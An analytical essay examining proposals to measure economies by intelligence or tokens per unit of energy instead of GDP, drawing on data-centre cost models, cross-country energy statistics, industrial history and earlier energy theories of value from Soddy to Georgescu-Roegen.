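In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith imagined hunters who need twice as much labour to kill a beaver as to kill a deer. He reasoned that one beaver would trade for two deer, because otherwise the hunters would all go after whichever animal got them more in trade for the same labour. If robots did the hunting and energy were the only thing in short supply, a beaver that took 2 kWh to catch would still trade for two deer that took 1 kWh each. With 100 kWh a day, the robots could catch 100 deer, 50 beavers or any mixture worth the same. Hours of work would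 affect neither prices nor output in this economy. Its output would depend on how much energy it had and how much its robots did with each unit.

The reasoning fails once anything besides energy is scarce. If beavers live only along a river that somebody owns, their price includes rent for the riverbank. Prices also depend on how long production takes. If a trap takes 1 kWh to make and must lie in the water for a year, and investors want a 20% return, the beaver sells for 1.2 deer although it took no more energy than one deer. In Binder's model of an automated economy, energy is the tightest constraint, but free energy would still speed up growth only modestly because machines and steel would take time to make.

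### Nadella's claim

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's CEO, made a similar argument about the present economy at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. In Digital Watch's transcript of the session, *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026), he calls tokens a new commodity that every economy must turn into growth, and claims that GDP growth "in any place will be directly correlated" with "tokens per dollar per watt". In a LinkedIn post, he called much the same ratio a formula for driving GDP growth. Nicholas Thompson, who runs The Atlantic and had interviewed Nadella, wrote that Nadella thought the ratio could also serve as a broader measure of output in an information economy.

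Nadella's unit, tokens per dollar per watt, is misleading if applied literally. If a company builds a second data centre identical to its first, it produces twice as many tokens, spends twice as many dollars and draws twice as many watts. Dividing tokens by dollars and then by watts now gives half the original figure, although neither data centre has got worse. The phrase makes sense only as two ratios, tokens per dollar and tokens per unit of energy, which can rank chips differently. An old chip that its owner has already paid off may produce cheap tokens but waste electricity.

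Energy is also a small part of what AI costs. Epoch AI models a typical American data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment and puts its total cost at $8.5 billion a year, including the cost of the capital tied up in it. The equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average, cooling and other overheads add 14% to its electricity use, and power costs 8.34 cents per kWh:

*1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million a year*

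Electricity is about 7% of the total, so a country that charged twice as much for it would raise the cost of running such a data centre by about 7%. Nadella told Fink that token prices halve every three months, and at that pace they fall by 7% in about ten days. The chips' lifespan matters far more than the price of electricity. In Epoch AI's model, the annual cost is about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven, a difference of ten times the electricity bill.

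*Solve Everything* forecasts that the price of machine cognition will fall towards the price of electricity. By these figures, the total cost of running the data centre is about 14 times the cost of its power, so most of that fall has yet to happen. Nadella's argument is stronger than his slogan suggests, because he also mentioned construction and chips as things a country must get cheaply. But a growth formula that includes those is close to the general claim that countries do better when their inputs cost less.

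Energy could still limit AI even if it is a small share of the cost. If tokens sell for just enough to cover all costs, each kWh brings the owner about $1.20 in revenue ($8.5 billion ÷ 7.1 billion kWh). An owner whose chips stood idle for lack of a grid connection would pay up to that much for power, 14 times the normal price. In a real shortage, the amount of AI a country could run would depend on its electricity supply, and output per kWh would matter a great deal. High bids would also give companies a strong reason to build their own generators, so such shortages may not last.

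### What comparisons between countries show

Countries that use more energy tend to produce more. *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution* (Contucci, Osabutey and Zimmaro, 2026) compares GDP and energy use across countries from 1965 to 2018. Contucci and colleagues' 2025 draft gives a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that the countries ranked in the same order on both measures. Much of this correlation is due to population size, since a country with more people generally produces more and uses more energy.

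Dividing GDP by energy use removes the effect of size and completely changes the ranking. The poorest group of countries, which includes Ethiopia, Haiti and Afghanistan, gets the most GDP from each unit of energy. This is partly because energy statistics leave out food, which fuels the manual work their economies rely on. Contucci and colleagues add 2.9 kWh per person per day, or about 1,060 kWh a year, to account for food. This hardly changes the ratio for rich countries but lowers it sharply for the poorest. Even with this correction, few people would want a headline measure that had ranked the poorest countries first.

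The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* describes how US economic growth also became less tied to electricity demand over time, as equipment became more efficient and services replaced manufacturing. Data centres' power use rose by 24% between 2005 and 2010, then levelled off at under 2% of the country's electricity until 2015, even though internet use grew enormously in those years.

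None of this tests Nadella's forecast directly, because AI still uses too little energy for any country's growth to have followed its use. Data centres use about 485 terawatt-hours a year, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounts for about a third of that, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use*. Nadella's other remarks suggest the link will be loose. He told Fink that firms would have to retrain staff and redesign their work before they saw gains, and that results would differ from firm to firm.

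In *Satya Nadella's fantasy economics of LLMs*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan objects that the link to growth may be weak even when tokens are cheap. He says language models tend to work better when people use them wastefully, feeding them as much text as possible. Cheaper tokens would then lead people to use more tokens and more energy, with no guarantee of more growth. Carrigan offers no data, but his impression fits the heavy use among frontier users that the median OpenAI researcher's $2,400 a day implies.

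### What a core metric has to do

GDP adds up different goods and services at the prices buyers pay, so a $30 haircut counts as much as ten $3 loaves of bread. It also covers every industry that sells anything. A replacement would have to do both at least as well.

Intelligence per unit of energy has no equivalent of prices, which put different goods and services on a common scale. Somebody would have to decide how many translated pages equal one medical diagnosis, and how either compares with a loaf of bread. Counting tokens would not solve this problem. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts tokens with dollars, which are interchangeable, because tokens vary in how much information they carry and how useful they are.

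Litowitz and colleagues trace the chain from sunlight and gas to electricity, chips, tokens and answers, and locate the economic value at the last step, where an answer reduces someone's uncertainty about a decision. Suppose a farmer can harvest today for $10,000 or wait a week. Waiting would bring $12,000 in dry weather and $4,000 in rain, an average of $8,000 if the two are equally likely, so she should harvest today. A perfect forecast would let her wait only when the week was going to be dry, which raises her average to $11,000. The forecast is therefore worth $1,000 to her but nothing to a neighbour who finished harvesting yesterday, although the AI used the same energy to produce it.

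Nadella seems to accept this point. He said the industry would lose its "social permission" to use scarce energy for tokens that did not improve things like health and education. Token counts don't measure those improvements.

The third difficulty is deciding which energy to count. If the ratio included only the energy that AI uses, it would cover about 0.5% of the world's electricity and leave out farming, transport and almost everything else. If it included all energy, a country could improve its score by doing less of everything except computing. Suppose a country uses 100 terawatt-hours a year, 10 of them in data centres that produce 1,000 units of intelligence, which gives a ratio of 10 units per terawatt-hour. If it halved its other energy use by closing its cement works and leaving homes unheated, the ratio would rise to about 18.

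### One factor out of three

The ratio still has a definite place in the arithmetic of an automated economy. The value of the work machines do is the product of three things:

*value of machine work = (value ÷ intelligence) × (intelligence ÷ energy) × energy*

The middle term is the proposed metric. The equation is true by definition, since intelligence and energy cancel out, so it explains nothing by itself. But it shows how little can follow from the middle term alone. Suppose machines become ten times more efficient and the economy gives them 20% more energy. They do 12 times as much work. How much more that work is worth depends on what happens to the value of each unit:

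| Value per unit of intelligence | Total value of machine work |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 12 times as much |
| Halves | 6 times as much |
| Falls eightfold | 1.5 times as much |
| Falls twentyfold | 0.6 times as much |

The value of each unit would probably fall, because people give machines the most valuable tasks first and competition passes lower costs on to customers. In the eightfold case, customers get 12 times as much work for 1.5 times as much money. They may be far better off, but neither figure measures how much they gain, and the tenfold gain in efficiency is an even worse measure of it.

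Korinek and McKelvey's estimates for the United States allow a rough version with real figures. Each year spending on running AI models rose 2.4-fold, the price of an answer fell 16-fold, the number of answers rose 39-fold and computing power roughly tripled. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the yearly improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware at about 40%, which means energy use probably rose about 2.2-fold. Answers per unit of energy must then have risen nearly 18-fold:

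*(1 ÷ 16) × 17.7 × 2.2 ≈ 2.4*

Judged by the middle term alone, this part of the economy appeared to be growing 18-fold a year, but the annual multiple for its revenue was less than a seventh as large. The calculation uses answers to test questions as the unit of intelligence. If that is the wrong unit, the middle term and the price would both change, but the spending would not.

### GDP per unit of energy in past industrial revolutions

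Contucci and colleagues would keep GDP but divide it by a country's total energy use. They call the result the economic productivity of energy. It is the inverse of energy intensity, a standard statistic, and they prefer it because it shows how much an economy can produce from a fixed supply of energy.

The main historical case is England and Wales between 1560 and 1900. Before industrialisation, the economy produced about $0.21 of GDP per kWh. After steam engines and coal arrived, the figure fell to $0.11, and it later recovered only to about $0.13. Output rose throughout, but the ratio fell because energy use rose faster. In Italy, which industrialised later, the ratio stayed stable over the same period. Electrification and microelectronics did not cause a similar fall in the Western countries with available data.

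Contucci and colleagues attribute the difference between steam and electricity to whether scientific theory came first. Engineers built steam engines before anyone understood the physics of heat, so the early ones were profitable but wasteful, whereas electrical engineers could use an established theory of electromagnetism. Contucci and colleagues consider AI "pre-scientific" because companies are deploying it widely without a settled theory of how well it can work. They think energy use could grow faster than output for a while, as it did with steam, or concern about sustainability could delay AI until it is efficient enough to keep output per unit of energy from falling.

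The explanation is plausible, but one steep fall in one country is weak evidence for it. England also had abundant coal near the surface, and firms have little reason to economise on a cheap fuel, however well they understand physics. Contucci and colleagues note that coal made the English case unusual. Their modern figures show the ratio rising almost in a straight line for 40 years in advanced economies, but they accept that these figures cannot separate the effect of better technology from that of a shift towards services.

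The English figures count against using any ratio of output to energy as the main measure of success. In the first industrial revolution, such a ratio collapsed and then partly recovered over a century, during the change that eventually made mass prosperity possible. Burning more coal per pound of output was worth it because coal was cheap and the cloth and iron were valuable. The ratio would have worked well as a warning for energy policy, but it could not have replaced GDP, because GDP is its numerator.

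### A century of energy-based value

Pal and Nadella are the latest in a long line of people who have wanted to put energy at the centre of economics. Frederick Soddy, a British chemist who won a Nobel prize for his work on radioactivity, argued in *Wealth, Virtual Wealth and Debt* (1926) that real wealth comes from flows of energy, above all sunlight, and wears out. Wheat rots, while a debt at 5% interest doubles every 14 years, so a society's debts can grow faster than its ability to pay them. He wanted the state to take over the creation of money from private banks and keep the price level steady.

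The Technocracy movement, which the engineer Howard Scott led in the United States in the 1930s, wanted to replace money with energy certificates. Engineers would run the economy and give every adult an equal allowance of certificates, which would expire after a fixed period and which nobody could lend or trade. The price of each product would be the amount of energy used to make it. Musk's suggestion that an economy could use "mass and energy" in place of dollars resembles this plan.

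Suppose goods and services were priced by the energy they use, and a table takes 50 kWh to make while a violin lesson takes 1 kWh, mostly to heat the room. People would want far more lessons than the town's teachers could give, and because the price could not rise to reduce demand, somebody would have to allocate places by queue, lottery or favour. Energy prices would also hide progress. If factories learned to make a table with 25 kWh, they could make twice as many tables from the same energy, but the total energy value of the tables would not change.

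The economist Friedrich Hayek attacked such schemes in the 1940s and named Soddy among his targets. He argued that engineers treat all units of energy as equal, although a unit's usefulness depends on where and when it is available. A kilowatt-hour on a winter evening, when the grid is stretched, is worth much more than one at noon in spring. No central office knows all these circumstances, but the people on the spot do, and they act on that knowledge when they buy and sell. In a 1945 essay, Hayek gave the example of tin. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and buyers all over the world use less of it without needing to know why.

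The ecologist Howard Odum tried to answer the objection that joules differ in quality by tracing each product back to the sunlight that had gone into it, directly or through other products. A calorie of beef therefore counts for much more than a calorie of the grain that fed the cow. This makes the accounting more consistent, but it still measures what went into a product, not whether anyone wants it.

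Odum also argued that evolution favours whatever captures and uses energy fastest, an idea he took from the mathematician Alfred Lotka and called the maximum power principle. It resembles Pal's first law but can lead to the opposite prediction. Suppose one engine burns 1 kWh of fuel an hour and turns 60% of it into work, while another burns 4 kWh an hour and turns only 30% of it into work. The first does 0.6 kWh of work an hour and the second does 1.2. If there is enough fuel, Odum's principle favours the second engine. Pal, who expects survival to depend on intelligence per unit of energy, would have to favour the first.

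The best modern evidence for an energy view comes from the physicist Robert Ayres and his colleague Benjamin Warr's work on "useful exergy". Exergy is energy adjusted for how much work it can do. When the surroundings are at 10°C, 1 kWh of heat at 30°C can do at most 0.066 kWh of work, while 1 kWh of electricity can do almost 1 kWh. Useful exergy is what remains after losses in engines, boilers and motors. In *Answering Questions of Geoeconomics requires the Basics of Energy* (2025), the energy researcher Carey King reviews the results and reports that the ratio of useful exergy to GDP in the United States and three other countries rose and fell during the twentieth century but was nearly constant on average. By contrast, the energy content of the fuels they burned fell steadily relative to GDP.

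King also cites findings that the efficiency of machines closely tracks total factor productivity in the United States and explains nearly all of it in Portugal. He suggests that GDP is largely a proxy for physical work. If he is right, energy efficiency lies behind much of what economists have called technical progress. But causation could run the other way, since people who become richer for other reasons buy more heating, cars and machinery. King also points out that useful exergy measures the heat a plastics factory uses rather than the plastic it makes, because the heat is the last stage that can be measured in joules.

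Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who played a leading part in bringing thermodynamics into economics, rejected the idea that energy determines value. He agreed that everything useful requires high-quality energy and matter, but so does a poisonous mushroom, which nobody wants. He thought the real product of an economy was the enjoyment of life. He also insisted that matter is scarce in its own right, because machines scatter material as they wear out and, in practice, energy alone cannot reverse this.

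### Whether AI changes the objections

AI weakens some of these objections, but not the main ones. Robots with cheap energy could mine poorer ores and recover more scrap, so an economy could stretch its materials further than Georgescu-Roegen expected. A central office with powerful AI could also process far more information than the planners Hayek had in mind, but it would still have to learn what each person would give up for, say, a violin lesson. The most reliable way to find out is to let people choose within a budget, and the rates at which they trade one thing for another are prices.

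AI also makes energy a worse guide to value than it was in the age of steel. Zeinali and colleagues measured $168 of net value per megajoule for GLM 5.2, or about $600 per kWh, while the world economy produces well under $1 of GDP per kWh. The comparison overstates AI's advantage, partly because it values the work at the wages of people whose pay would fall if machines did it on a large scale. But even if the AI figure were ten times lower, a kilowatt-hour used for legal or engineering work would be worth far more than one used to make cement. King's rough proportion between work and GDP held in economies that used energy mostly to move and heat things.

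Full automation would strengthen the case for intelligence per unit of energy as the core metric if competition drove all prices down to cost and energy were the only significant cost. But in a real automated economy, the owners of chips, land and ores would still earn an income, so energy would not be the only cost.

### Other proposed replacements

Diamandis and Wissner-Gross propose an Abundance Capability Index, a national scoreboard that does not depend on energy alone. According to Ray Data Co's summary of the relevant chapter of *Solve Everything*, they drop GDP because falling costs shrink the value of transactions while people's capabilities grow rapidly. The index measures how efficiently a country turns energy into computing, how quickly it sets targets for AI to solve, how trustworthy its data are, and how much of its procurement pays for results.

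An index of this kind needs weights, and they can decide the result. Take two imaginary countries with scores out of 100:

| | Energy to computing | Targets | Data | Procurement | Average, equal weights | Average, energy counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 66 |
| Country B | 50 | 80 | 70 | 50 | 62.5 | 60 |

Country B leads if all four parts count equally, but doubling the weight on energy puts Country A ahead. GDP's weights come from the prices buyers pay, whereas a committee would set these. All four parts also measure a country's readiness to produce abundance, so a government could score well while its citizens still waited for cheaper homes and medicine.

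In *From Gold and Grain to Petabytes and Petaflops* (United Nations University, 2026), the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, describes a Silicon Index that would rate a country's future potential by its data, computing power, digital infrastructure and skills. He pairs it with the Intelligent Domestic Product of Yilei Shao, who writes about "silicon-based economics". Her measure covers the intelligence a country actually produces from its chips. A high Silicon Index with a low Intelligent Domestic Product would indicate idle capacity. Marwala presents both as complements to GDP.

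Shao holds that intelligence is replacing energy as the main factor of production, just as energy once replaced muscle. That is awkward for Pal, whose metric keeps energy as the thing to economise on. Shao's measure, Intelligent Domestic Product, also needs a unit. If statisticians valued intelligence in dollars, the measure would look much like Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP, and ordinary GDP would already include much of it. If they counted tokens or correct answers, they would again have to compare translated pages with diagnoses.

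The investment bank Morgan Stanley has suggested a measure called "Gross Domestic Intelligence", which Moneywise describes as a gauge of a country's data centres, hardware, computing power and specialist knowledge. The bank offered it to investors as an extra way to compare countries' competitiveness, which is a modest and sensible use for a capacity score.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) takes the opposite approach and starts from the purpose of output. It would keep GDP as an account of production but add accounts of human flourishing, partly because GDP counts repairing cyberattack damage as output and ignores who gets the income. On this approach, growth that makes society worse off is not progress. The same criticisms apply with more force to intelligence per unit of energy, since an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers and one that defends them could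 score the same. People disagree about what a good life contains, which makes flourishing difficult to account for, but it is the right thing to try to measure.

### Where the ratio is useful

Intelligence per unit of energy is most useful where the supply of power is fixed and the work is all of one kind. Singapore, a small island with little room for power stations, stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and from 2022 chose among applicants partly by energy efficiency. For a government in that position, getting twice as much computing from the same grid connection is a clear gain. A company that knows which tasks it wants done can also use the ratio to choose between models, provided it compares the value of the results too.

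Planners can use intelligence per unit of energy to forecast electricity demand, since the electricity used equals the amount of computing divided by its energy efficiency. Epoch AI finds that the power needed to train the leading models has been doubling every year while hardware efficiency improves by 40% a year, which implies that the computing used to train them has grown about 2.8-fold a year (2 × 1.4). Energy use has therefore risen sharply even as the ratio improved, so a better ratio does not mean that AI is saving energy.

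The case for putting intelligence per unit of energy at the centre of economics would be stronger if energy's share of the cost of AI rose a great deal. For electricity to reach half the cost of Epoch AI's model data centre at present power prices, the yearly cost of everything else would have to fall from about $7.9 billion to $0.6 billion. Cheap, long-lived chips could raise energy's share, and so could a long power shortage that drove up electricity prices.

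Comparing regions would also help test Nadella's forecast, because waiting times for grid connections differ greatly between them for reasons that often have little to do with their economic prospects. The forecast would have real support if regions that got power sooner went on to grow faster outside construction and the technology industry, not just in data centres.

The most direct test would be whether relative prices in the most automated industries move towards relative energy content as machines replace workers. Researchers could use input-output tables to add up the energy that goes into each product, including the energy its suppliers use. In the economy of robot hunters, the two would match exactly. Researchers could also study the effects of power cuts. If a 10% cut in electricity reduced the value of an automated industry's output by about 10% month after month, while changes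 in working hours made no difference, energy would have taken over the role that labour has now.
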